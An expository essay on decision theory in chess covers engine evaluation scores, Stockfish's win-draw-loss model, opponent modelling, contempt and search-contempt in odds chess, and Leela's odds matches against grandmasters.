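where $y$ runs over the positions that one legal move can produce. This is backward induction. Maschler and colleagues describe it as folding up the game tree: work out what the players can force from some later position, replace everything below that position with the result, and repeat on the smaller tree. At the first move, this gives the perfect-play value of chess. Only the order of the results matters here, so any number between 0 and 1 would do as well as ½.

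Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, write the same idea as a Bellman equation, from dynamic programming. The value of a move is the average value of the positions that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, assuming the player always continues with her best move. In chess, the next position is uncertain because it depends on the opponent's reply. The equation reduces to the rule above if he is certain to find his best reply, but it can give a different value if he might make a mistake.

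It is much easier to prove that chess has a perfect-play value than to find it. Maschler and colleagues give a second proof of the theorem that takes only a few lines, though it does not help anyone find a winning or drawing strategy. "White has a winning strategy" means that White has a first move such that, for every reply, White has a second move such that, for every reply, and so on until White wins. If that is false, then for every first move by White, Black has a reply such that, for every second move by White, Black has a reply, and so on until White fails to win. Black therefore has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. The same argument works with the colours reversed, so if neither side can force a win, both can force a draw.

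Finding the perfect-play value of an unfinished game by backward induction would usually take far too long. If players had 30 legal moves at every turn and games lasted 40 moves a side, there would be $30^{80}$ possible games, or about $10^{118}$. A computer that checked $10^{30}$ of them every second would need about $10^{88}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Programs can save a lot of work by merging move orders that lead to the same position and by skipping moves that can't affect the answer, but the savings are far too small. Backward induction is practical only when very few pieces are left. Programmers have used it to build endgame tablebases, which store the perfect-play value of every position with a handful of pieces.

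### Material, random play and learned predictions

In all other positions, a program searches some way ahead, stops, and uses an evaluation function to estimate the value that searching the rest of the tree would have given. The simplest function counts material. It gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. This assumes that a rook is worth the same wherever it stands, and that nobody is about to capture anything. In the middle of a queen trade, the count puts one player nine points ahead, although she will lose her own queen on the next move.

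It isn't obvious what a score like this is supposed to estimate. In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (1987), Abramson and Korf complained that textbooks called it the "worth", "merit", "strength" or "promise" of a position without defining any of these terms. One school took it to be an estimate of the position's value under perfect play, which nobody could check in a real game. Another judged an evaluation function by how well a program using it played, which mixes up the quality of the function with the quality of the search.

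Abramson and Korf proposed a precise definition. The expected outcome of a position is the average result if both players choose all their remaining moves at random:

$$E = \sum_{\ell} P_\ell V_\ell ,$$

where $V_\ell$ is the result of finished game $\ell$ and $P_\ell$ is the chance that random play reaches it. At a position with five legal moves, each has a chance of 1/5, and $P_\ell$ is the product of these chances along the way.

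Nobody plays at random, so defining a position's worth by the results of random play can go badly wrong. Suppose I have two candidate moves, each allowing three replies, and after any reply I have three possible moves, all of which end the game. If I play the first candidate, all my final moves win after two of the replies, and all of them lose after the third. If I play the second, exactly one of my final moves wins, whatever the reply. Random play wins 67% of the time after the first candidate and 33% after the second. But if both sides play well, the second candidate wins and the first loses, because my opponent will choose the third reply.

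Abramson and Korf thought that strong positions would usually be easier to win for any player, including a random one, and that only experiments could settle whether this was good enough. They ran three sets:

- On small versions of noughts and crosses and the disc-flipping game Othello, they compared the recommended moves with the best moves from complete searches. Expected outcome made about a sixth as many errors as a standard evaluation function for noughts and crosses, and about a third as many as one for Othello that gives each square a weight.
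- On the full Othello board, they estimated expected outcome from a sample of random games. Without looking ahead, this player beat the weighted-squares player 48–2 and finished with 1,973 discs to 894. It often needed as much as an hour for a move, while its opponent never needed more than two seconds.
- To make the method faster, they used regression to find square weights that predicted the sampled estimates. Two sets of learned weights played about as well as two sets chosen by experts, in matches of 400 games with up to three moves of lookahead. All four easily beat random weights.

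These results are better evidence that the definition is usable than that it is the right one. The Othello opponent was weak by the standards of the time, and Abramson and Korf warned against relying on expected outcome in endgames, where an average over a few possible finishes can be very misleading. They also trained a fifth set of weights to predict the final difference in discs, and it was rated 25 to 85 points above the others. But Othello ratings at the time depended heavily on the margin of victory, so the rating method may account for part of this gain. The same question about margins arises with Go programs.

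Later programs replaced random players with competent ones. AlphaZero, for example, predicts the average result of games between players like itself. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaZero, at first also predicted this single number. In February 2019 (Lc0, 2023), it introduced networks that predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately (Lc0, *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020). Users can therefore decide for themselves how much a draw is worth.

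Stockfish is the most widely used chess engine. According to Maharaj and colleagues, its developers trained a small neural network to predict the score its older, hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. The network's score is therefore a prediction of another score, and converting it into a probability of winning takes a further step.

### An aid that a good player overrides

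One argument holds that a chess program's evaluation score is a disposable aid to winning, even though it resembles a utility function in being a number attached to a position that the program chooses moves to increase. Suppose a programmer is given the rules of chess and asked to write a program for a tournament. The only utilities in the task are those of a win, a draw and a loss. She will invent a score because the program would otherwise have no basis for choosing between moves until its search reached the end of the game, and by then it would probably have lost most of its pieces. She will change the score whenever a different one wins more games, and she will let the program sacrifice a queen whenever that leads to checkmate. On this view, a good player ignores the score whenever it conflicts with winning.

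A chess engine's estimate of a position can change greatly as it searches longer, as it did with Plaskett's Puzzle. Gijs van Breukelen composed this endgame study in 1970, and it became famous in 1987, when the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal solved it. White wins with a long series of forcing moves, including a bishop sacrifice when already behind in material. Maharaj and colleagues gave the position to Stockfish 14. After 77 seconds, the engine's best score for White was −2.84 pawns, which they converted to a 16% chance of winning, and the winning move wasn't among its first five choices. After 18 minutes, it ranked the winning move first and scored it at +3.99 pawns, or a 91% chance of winning.

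The position was a win for White under perfect play all along, and Stockfish's objective hadn't changed. Only its estimate had changed, as a player's beliefs change when she notices a tactic. An evaluation score belongs with the probabilities in an expected utility calculation rather than with the utilities.

The argument exaggerates how freely a program can override its score. A program ignores a position's score once it has searched beyond that position, but at the edge of the search it has only the score to use. Lc0 never searched far enough to solve a slightly corrected version of the puzzle. After examining 60 million positions, it gave the winning move a 4.9% chance and had spent 92.5% of its effort on a different move. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, it found the forced checkmate after 5.5 million positions.

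The scale of the score matters even less than its accuracy, at least for choosing moves. A minimax search only compares scores to find which is higher, so squaring every positive score, for example, wouldn't change its choices if the order stayed the same. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, programmers can process a program's evaluations in any way that preserves the order of the moves. The displayed numbers therefore don't need a fixed relation to the chance of winning.

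### One score at different stages of the game

Stockfish's developers publish a model that makes this relation explicit. The Stockfish FAQ explains that a displayed advantage of one pawn now means a 50% chance of winning, whatever the actual number of pawns, and that 0.0 means an almost certain draw. A copy of an older version of the program's source code on Hugging Face shows the formula, which is a logistic curve:

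$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-s)/b}} .$$

Here $s$ is the program's internal score, $a$ is the score that gives a 50% chance of winning, and $b$ controls how gradually the chance rises. The chance of losing comes from the same formula with $-s$ in place of $s$, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw.

Both $a$ and $b$ depend on how far the game has progressed. Stockfish's developers used to measure this by the number of moves played, and they now use the material left on the board. The *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains the count, which adds up both sides' pieces at the usual values and comes to 78 at the start. The developers last updated the model on 1 September 2026, using about 109 million positions from 2 million games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the new parameters. If $m$ is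 the material count divided by 58, then

$$a = -142.72m^3 + 372.35m^2 - 340.71m + 415.23,$$
$$b = 5.94m^3 + 15.61m^2 - 30.58m + 69.64.$$

The table below uses these formulas to convert three internal scores into chances of winning.

| Material left | Example | Score 200 | Score 304 | Score 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | All the pieces | 24% | 57% | 84% |
| 58 | Each side has lost a queen and a pawn | 15% | 50% | 83% |
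| 30 | Two rooks and five pawns each | 12% | 44% | 80% |
| 17 | Rook and four pawns against rook and three | 9% | 35% | 71% |

A score of 304 gives a 57% chance of winning on a full board but only 35% in a rook endgame. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) includes the developers' comment, from when they first added the model, that +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in the late endgame. A plausible reason is that a small advantage has more ways to grow while there are still pieces to attack with, whereas many endgames with an extra pawn are drawn.

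In every cell of the table, the chance of losing is about 0.1% or less, so almost all the games that aren't won are draws. How much the phase affects a player's utility therefore depends on how much she values a draw. If she values a draw at a half, the score of 304 is worth 0.79 on a full board and 0.67 in the rook endgame. If a draw is enough to win her the match, the same score is worth almost exactly 1 in both.

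The September update changed only the numbers that Stockfish displays, not its moves. A position that showed about +0.78 before the update shows about +1.00 after it. But even within Stockfish, the phase effect means that a line with a higher internal score can have a lower estimated chance of winning. Suppose one line keeps all the pieces on the board with a score of 300, and another trades queens with a score of 310. A search that compares the scores picks the trade, although the model estimates a 56% chance of winning for the first line and 53% for the second. The trade may still be the better move, because the model averages over very different positions with the same material, and the position after the trade may be better than average.

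Defining a win probability for an unfinished game from past results requires choosing which positions to average over. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* suggests choosing some features of a position, such as its score and game phase, and finding how often positions with those features were won in a fixed collection of games. The contributor acknowledges that the result depends on the features and the collection. For example, adding "has opposite-coloured bishops" to the features would change the probability for the same position.

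It depends on the players too. The chess site Lichess uses this formula, which the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ is the displayed score in hundredths of a pawn. It gives 59% for an advantage of one pawn. Since it gives 50% for a level position, draws must count as half a win. On the same basis, Stockfish's model gives about 75%, from 50% wins and nearly 50% draws. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on Lichess, explains that the site fitted its curve to games by players rated about 2300 there, so it underestimates how often grandmasters win with an advantage in slow games. Lichess's formula also has no term for the phase of the game. Stockfish's model assumes that both sides are equally strong, so a player facing a much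 weaker opponent would need to adjust it.

### When a single move matters

Most positions in a game may not matter much. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) measured how much a player gains from a few good moves. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at the same reduced strength. A few times in each game, a third copy at full strength could replace White's move with its own. The average scores below count a draw as half a point.

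| Moves replaced | At random | At well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.585 | – |

One better move at the right moment was worth more than five at random moments. This is probably because the weaker copy's own move was good enough in most positions, or because later mistakes by both sides made the difference unimportant. The value of a better move is the expected score after it minus the expected score after the move the player would have made anyway. The importance of a tennis point is defined similarly, as the difference in expected result between winning and losing it.

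In a simple version of the method, the helper intervenes when its move would raise White's estimated expected score by more than a fixed threshold. With one intervention available, the best threshold was 0.205. With three, it was 0.133 for the first, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third. A helper with several interventions left can use one on a modest improvement, but it should save the last for a larger one. The same improvement may therefore justify intervening in one position but not in another, depending on what may happen later in the game. Keren also tested a version that compared intervening now with waiting for the next opportunity and kept the better result. It gained only another 0.018, so the ordinary method seldom missed a much better moment.

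The results don't establish whether the critical moments come mainly in the middlegame or the endgame, because Keren sorted them by the size of the improvement. Keren does mention that unusually large improvements occur late in the game, which hints at an effect of phase. The game's result was also easier to predict from the position at move 30 than at move 5, so an estimated expected score above a half was more reliable at the later stage. This need not contradict Stockfish's model, in which a given internal score wins less often in the endgame, because Keren started from estimates that Stockfish had already converted to expected scores, and Keren's players were weaker. A weak player has more chances to throw away an advantage when many moves remain.

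Humans lose their advantages more often than engines do. Keren compared games that reached equally good positions by the same move number and found that humans then scored about 0.08 less than engines on average. The gap was larger later in the game and for bigger advantages, and smaller for stronger players. A human player should therefore not treat an engine's estimate of 90% as her own chance.

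### Drifting in a won endgame

A player who maximises her chance of winning may have trouble finishing a game even from a winning position. Suppose she has a king and queen against a lone king. Dozens of moves keep the win, and they all have the same value under perfect play. If her utility depends only on winning, she has no reason to prefer a move that brings checkmate closer. She can move her queen back and forth for a while, and every move will be optimal.

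In chess, she can't move back and forth forever, because her opponent can claim a draw by repetition, or after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. With perfect calculation, she would still win. Backward induction works on game situations, which include the earlier moves, so the value of moving back and forth falls to that of a draw as soon as she no longer has time to force checkmate. She might waste 30 moves before she had to make progress.

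An imperfect player can miss that moment. If her evaluation considers only the pieces on the board, it gives a position the same value with 49 moves left before the draw as with one. The inputs to AlphaZero's network include move and repetition counts, so it could learn the difference, but a small error in a predicted probability is enough to hide it. In Stockfish's model with 17 points of material, an internal score of 1,000 gives a 99.997% chance of winning, and 1,500 gives a higher one. The program rounds its output to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so both appear as 100% and the model can no longer help her decide whether to go from one to the other.

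Long games also give an imperfect player more chances to make a mistake. If she has a 0.1% chance of throwing away the win on each move, then 100 unnecessary moves reduce her chance of winning by almost 10%. She therefore has a reason to finish quickly even if she doesn't care how long the game takes.

When several moves look equally likely to win, an engine can choose between them by estimating how far away the end of the game is. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes Lc0's "moves left head", a neural network output added in April 2020 that predicts how many plies, or single moves by one side, remain. Stockfish counts the plies to a tablebase position known to be won. According to the Stockfish FAQ, when the program finds a forced route to such a position, versions since 16 report a score of 200 pawns minus 0.01 for each ply needed to reach it, so 199.50 means the position is 50 plies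 away. No real position has an advantage of 200 pawns, but the deduction makes the program prefer the shorter route.

Combining a preference for speed with a preference for winning needs some care. A program could subtract a small penalty for each remaining ply from its probability of winning. If the penalty were 0.1 percentage points, it would accept a 1-point fall in its chance of winning to finish 10 plies sooner, which may be too much. Another rule would treat probabilities within 0.1 points of each other as equal and choose the shorter game. That can produce preferences that go in a circle. Suppose three moves have these estimates:

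| Move | Chance of winning | Plies left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.95% | 60 |
| B | 99.88% | 40 |
| C | 99.81% | 20 |

The rule ranks B above A and C above B because each is shorter, but it ranks A above C because A is 0.14 points more likely to win. These rankings are not transitive, so no utility function can represent them. It is safest to use an exact distance when a tablebase or search can provide one, because the program then doesn't trade any chance of winning for speed.

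### An attitude to strategic risk

Someone could estimate every probability correctly and still not know how much she wanted to play a given position. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, asked what it would take to assign a utility to playing a game, as people do for a lottery. A later chapter, *The expected utility of playing a game* (2009), explains that the question came up when Roth was teaching graduate students and couldn't tell them which comparisons between games the Shapley value justified.

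The Shapley value is a standard measure of a player's prospects in a cooperative game, where groups of players can work together and share what they earn. It is the average amount a player adds to a group when players join one at a time in random order. For the three equally strong Diplomacy players under draw-size scoring, each player's value is 1/3 of a win.

If two of the three players form an alliance against the third, none of them will get their Shapley value of 1/3. Roth proved that the Shapley value is a player's utility for the game if and only if she is neutral towards both ordinary risk, which comes from lotteries, and strategic risk, which comes from not knowing how her dealings with other players will turn out. A player might be neutral towards ordinary risk but still prefer a certain quarter of a win to negotiating for an average of a third.

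Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, measures a player's strategic risk by the variance of the amount she adds. In one example, three players all have a Shapley value of 20. The first adds between 0 and 42, depending on when she joins, with a variance of 299. The third adds between 6 and 36, with a variance of 155. Someone who disliked strategic risk would rather be the third player.

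Chess with two perfect players has no strategic risk of this kind. If the players' draw values add to 1, White can guarantee the perfect-play value of the game, Black can guarantee the rest, and they gain nothing by cooperating. Kargin calls such games additive and shows that their uncertainty is zero. Roth's formula would therefore give White the perfect-play value, which nobody knows.

The distinction is still useful for real players. Suppose a player in a tie-break where a draw is impossible can either let a coin decide the game or play on from a position she thinks she will win half the time. If she cares only about winning and treats her own estimate like any other probability, she should be indifferent. Many people would have a preference, perhaps because they don't trust the estimate, or because they enjoy outwitting someone or hate being outwitted. Curvature in her utility function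 can't explain the preference, because there are only two outcomes. Either she cares about something besides the result, or she treats uncertainty about an opponent differently from uncertainty about a coin. The second attitude is close to Hart and colleagues' extra axiom, under which a player assumes that her opponent will use any control he has against her.

As in Roth's setting, a chess player's preferences over wins, draws and coin tosses don't automatically determine how much she values a position that she has to play against somebody. His calculations with coalitions don't transfer to a game with two opposed players, however, and his theorem doesn't establish which attitude a chess player should have.

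### Correct moves and sound procedures

Herbert Simon and Jonathan Schaeffer, writing about chess, distinguished substantive rationality, which is choosing the correct move in a position, from procedural rationality, which is using a sound procedure to find a move. A player who could work backwards through the whole game tree from the final positions would not need this distinction. For all other players, maximising expected utility includes deciding how long to think, which moves to examine and when to trust an evaluation.

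Stockfish's first answer to Plaskett's Puzzle was wrong because it missed a winning move, but its search procedure is harder to criticise. The search took so long to find the win because it examines unpromising moves less deeply, and giving up a bishop when already behind usually doesn't merit a deeper search. A program that examined every such sacrifice to the end would have solved the puzzle sooner but would probably have lost more games.

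## Odds chess against weaker opponents

In odds chess, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. An engine that starts without a knight or a queen would presumably lose against perfect play, although nobody has proved this. Yet Lc0 (Leela) has beaten strong grandmasters from such positions.

If a position is lost, minimax can't recommend a move. It assumes the best reply to everything, so no move has any chance of winning or drawing, and every move has the same expected utility:

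$$0\cdot u(\text{win}) + 0\cdot u(\text{draw}) + 1\cdot u(\text{loss}) = u(\text{loss}).$$

Only different probabilities can break the tie. Making a win ten times as valuable wouldn't break it, and neither would changing the value of a draw. The player therefore needs an opponent model, which gives a probability to each reply this particular opponent might make.

In practice, an ordinary engine breaks the tie using its evaluation scores, picking the move that scores highest against the best replies it can find. This limits the damage against an opponent who plays perfectly, but it may not be the best way to get a human to make mistakes.

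### Two losing moves

Suppose Ann has a lost position, draws are impossible, and she can choose between two moves. The first, a trap, gives check and leaves Ben two legal replies. The reply that keeps his win is hard to find, while the one that lets Ann win looks natural. The second, a quiet move, leaves him 20 legal replies. Eight obvious ones keep his win, and the other twelve let Ann win.

| Ben's skill | Finds the hard reply | Finds an easy reply | Ann wins with the trap | Ann wins with the quiet move |
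|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Club player | 30% | 98% | 70% | 2% |
| Grandmaster | 90% | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row comes from counting replies, and the figures for the club player and the grandmaster are invented. The club player finds the hard reply less often than a random mover because he tends to play the natural reply instead.

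Both of Ann's moves have a perfect-play value of 0, but the quiet move is better against a random mover and the trap is better against a club player or a grandmaster. Ann's utilities are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in every row. If she doesn't know whether Ben is a club player or moves at random, she should average over the two rows. The quiet move is then better only if she is more than 87% sure that he moves at random.

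### Models of players who make mistakes

In some endgames, a tablebase proves that one side is lost. Haworth (2003), in *Reference fallible endgame play*, asked how the losing side should choose among moves that are equally good against perfect play. His main case was king and queen against king and rook, where the side with the queen needs up to 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate.

Haworth defined a range of imaginary players, each with a competence $c$. In a simple version of his model, where all of a player's moves keep the win, a move that leaves the win $d_i$ moves away has the probability

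$$P_i = \frac{d_i^{-c}}{\sum_j d_j^{-c}}.$$

If one move leaves a win in 10 and another a win in 12, a player with $c = 0$ is equally likely to choose either. A player with $c = 6$ chooses the faster win 75% of the time, and one with $c = 20$ chooses it 97% of the time. As $c$ grows, the player approaches infallibility. If $c$ is negative, the player prefers worse moves.

Haworth applied the model to two games in which the grandmaster Walter Browne had the queen against Ken Thompson's program BELLE, which used the tablebase. BELLE apparently chose at random among the moves that held out longest against perfect play. It drew the first game under the 50-move rule, and Browne won the second on the 50th move.

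In one position from the second game, BELLE had two such rook moves. One delayed defeat longer on average against weak players, and the other did so against players with $c$ above 6. In another position, three different moves were best in turn as the opponent's skill rose. A third position had a move that was best against both a random mover and a nearly infallible player, but not against most players in between. So an opponent model can't always be a simple scale from cautious to risky play.

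The defender can also estimate an opponent's skill during the game. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to have $c = 1$ or $c = 20$, and Ben then chooses the win in 12 over the win in 10. A player with $c = 1$ does this 45% of the time, and a player with $c = 20$ does it 2.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, Ann's probability that Ben is the weaker player rises from 50% to about 95%.

Haworth did the same calculation with Browne's moves, starting from equal probabilities for every whole-number value of $c$ from 0 to 50. The estimate of $c$ rose during the first 14 moves and fell sharply after a few slower ones, but never went below 17. If Browne played like someone with $c = 20$, choosing the best of the tied moves would have gained BELLE an average of about a quarter of a move in the second game, where one extra move would have been enough for a draw.

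Tablebases don't cover the middlegame, so models of ordinary play need another measure of how bad a move is. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan uses an engine's scores. If the best move has probability $p_1$ and another move is $\delta_i$ pawns worse, his basic model gives the other move the probability

$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^k\right)},$$

with $p_1$ chosen so that the probabilities add to 1. A small $s$ describes a player who is sensitive to small differences between moves, and $k$ describes how consistently he avoids large mistakes. With $s = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, a player with two moves 0.3 pawns apart finds the better one about 77% of the time. If $s$ is 0.2, he finds it about 70% of the time.

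Ben often misses the hard reply to Ann's trap, but both formulas make that reply likely because it is far better than the alternative. They measure how much a mistake worsens a player's position but not how hard the mistake is to see. Haworth allowed for this by letting a user add weights for habits, such as a fondness for giving check.

Maia, a series of neural networks first released in 2020, learns such habits from records of human games. It predicts the move a person with a given rating would play. The original networks each covered a band of ratings and matched the human's move about half the time. A model like this can learn that people overlook a quiet retreat even when it is clearly the best move.

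### From contempt to search-contempt

Engines used a much cruder opponent model, called contempt, long before networks like Maia existed. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes it as a draw score that reflects how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent. Against a weaker opponent, the program gives draws a negative score and so avoids them.

Contempt can also vary with the game phase. Pettersson (2007), in *Contempt factor*, set it at half a pawn in the opening, a quarter of a pawn in the middlegame and zero in the endgame for his program Mediocre. In the opening, Mediocre would therefore accept a repetition only if it was more than half a pawn behind. Pettersson didn't explain the three values, but a weaker opponent presumably has fewer chances to go wrong as the game nears its end.

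Contempt lowers the score a chess program gives a draw, which compensates for undervaluing the chance to play on against a weaker opponent. Suppose a level position is worth 0.65 points to a strong player facing a weak one. An evaluation function that assumes equal players scores the position at zero, the same as a draw, so the program has no reason to avoid a repetition. Lowering the draw's score gives it a reason without requiring a change in utility, since the program's designer can still value a draw at half a win.

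This adjustment only helps when the program's search finds a draw. It can't rank two moves that both lead to long games, and a program that is a knight down, with a score of −3, will still choose a draw scored at −0.5. It is also easy to set badly. The Chessprogramming wiki's example of too much respect is a 1990 tournament game in which the program Échec, with a score of about +4 pawns, repeated the position against Mephisto.

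In 2023, Lc0's developers introduced a form of contempt that rescales the network's win, draw and loss probabilities to fit a rating level and a rating gap between the players, both supplied by the user. For knight odds, they suggested a level of 2700 and an advantage of 250 points.

A separate setting controls the draw score. At 0, a draw counts as it does in ordinary chess, and at −1 it counts as a loss for White. A user can therefore change her utilities without changing her beliefs about the opponent, or change only her beliefs, as odds chess requires.

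This form of contempt doesn't change the network's initial estimate of which moves are worth searching. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the next step, which was to retrain the network itself on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. According to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks trained for particular odds were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone.

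But the search still undermined the opponent model. Leela searches by repeatedly visiting positions. On each visit, it follows one line of moves, evaluates a new position at the end, and updates the average value of every move in that line. It favours moves with a high average, with a bonus for promising moves that it has rarely tried. It picks the opponent's replies in the same way, from the opponent's point of view, so a longer search concentrates more on the opponent's best reply and comes closer to minimax.

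Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how the search treats the opponent:

1. It searches a position where the opponent is to move in the usual way until the position has had a fixed number of visits.
2. It then records each reply's share of those visits.
3. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.
4. It keeps searching the player's own moves in the usual way throughout.

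Suppose the limit is ten visits, and the first ten after Ann's trap are split seven to Ben's natural reply and three to the hard one. An ordinary search would find that the hard reply wins for Ben, send nearly all later visits there, and value the trap at almost nothing. Search-contempt keeps the hard reply's share of visits at 30% and so estimates Ann's chance of winning at about 70%.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table shows how often Leela won.

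| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search won less often with 20,000 positions than with 800, although its evaluations were presumably more accurate. Joshi argues that beyond a certain point, Leela starts to play as a strong engine would in normal chess, preparing for replies that its opponent is unlikely to find. Search-contempt let Leela search deeper for its own moves without assuming a stronger opponent, and its results kept improving. This comparison is the best evidence that the opponent model mattered, because both methods valued a win equally. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

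### A second engine as the opponent

A program can also use a second engine to predict the opponent's moves. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) applies this method to normal chess. For each legal move, the second engine predicts one reply, and the main engine evaluates the resulting position. The program then plays the move with the best evaluation. This turns a two-player game into a one-player decision problem, much like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern described for Robinson Crusoe.

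In one experiment, Stockfish evaluated the positions, predicted the replies and played as the opponent. The predictions were sometimes wrong because the same engine can choose different moves on different occasions. The combined program beat its opponent 8–2 when the engines had half a second, won 5½–4½ with two seconds, and tied 10–10 with five.

These matches were short, and the opponent got only as much computing power as the program spent evaluating one of its legal moves. A simpler version that predicted no replies still won 6½–3½ at half a second and tied 5–5 at two seconds, so much of the gain at half a second could have come from the program's extra computing power. The experiments also didn't test whether the method can exploit a weaker player. Gundawar and colleagues advise against assuming the opponent is weaker, and recommend a predictor at least as strong as the real opponent.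 If the predictor is too weak, the program may choose a disastrous move because it expects a poor reply.

### Leela against grandmasters

The table shows Leela's results against five grandmasters. Draws count as half a point.

| Opponent | Odds | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
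| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | Lost 14–20 | 41% |

Against Navara, Leela used only an ordinary network and a contempt setting. Later, against Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, it used a network trained for odds games. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results of both matches. In the games with three minutes per player and two extra seconds a move, Navara scored 75% over six games and Liang 20% over ten, a large difference despite the small samples.

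Marcogio9 compares the unofficial match against Lenderman, played at 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move, to earlier matches in which the engine Komodo Dragon gave grandmasters knight odds. Komodo Dragon scored 33% in those matches, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, did better than most. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the odds versions of Leela, reported the result in a forum post quoted by Father. Other players from the world top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins.

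The most recent result was at queen-for-knight odds, where Leela starts without its queen and the human without a knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to make a plus score over 30 consecutive blitz games. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan, Max Warmerdam, Jorden van Foreest and Keith Arkell tried and failed, though van Foreest played only three games. Xiong had a losing record on his first day before he won the prize. He said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds version had helped. The games Leela lost averaged more than 70 moves.

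Humans do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 rook-odds games in which the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela, playing at blitz speed, won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. In blitz, it had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 at the same odds against players from the world top 50. Leela's performance rating was 2321 in the Jerusalem games and 2909 in the blitz games, a gap of nearly 600 points. A useful opponent model therefore has to account for the clock, because the same person misses fewer hard replies with more time.

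Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, which compares moves with Stockfish's evaluations. Some players lost with 90–92%. The project estimates that, with this much time, a human would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

These matches don't show how much the opponent model contributes, because Leela is also far stronger than any of its opponents. But Leela does sometimes play an objectively weaker move to make the game harder for a human. The blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, a move that an equally strong opponent would probably punish. According to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the odds versions are much better than normal engines at giving odds to programs trained on human games. Their advantage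 is probably smaller against traditional engines, as one would expect if part of it comes from predicting human mistakes.

### Should rationality restrict beliefs about an opponent?

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, defended a general version of what Leela's developers do. They argued that a player should form her own probabilities about what her opponent will do and then maximise expected utility. They thought this made some of game theory's main distinctions less important, including the one between zero-sum and other games, but made the distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly more important.

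Odds chess fits both claims well. Ann's choice between the trap and the quiet move depends on how likely she thinks each of Ben's replies is, and knowing that the game is zero-sum doesn't help her choose. Repetition matters because the players learn something about each other from each game, as Xiong's recovery after his first day suggests.

In a comment with the same title, Harsanyi (1982) replied that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring important information. Players often know that their opponents are rational and expect others to be rational too. Game theory's solutions are meant to describe how to act rationally in that situation, so a player shouldn't believe whatever she likes about an opponent.

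How much this objection matters in odds chess depends on what "rational" means. If a rational player always finds the best reply, Ann's beliefs have to match the last row of her table, where both moves lose. Under Harsanyi's restriction, she then has no reason to choose one move over the other. But a grandmaster can want to win, know that Ann wants to win, and still miss a move because he has three minutes for the game. If "rational" allows for such mistakes, the term fits the grandmaster's row and probably the club player's too. Ann then needs evidence about how people play, which she can't get by assuming they are rational.

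Harsanyi also made the weaker claim that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality. This seems right. Haworth's and Regan's models both start from the best move and assign lower probabilities to worse moves. Without considering perfect play, it would be hard to say which human moves were mistakes.

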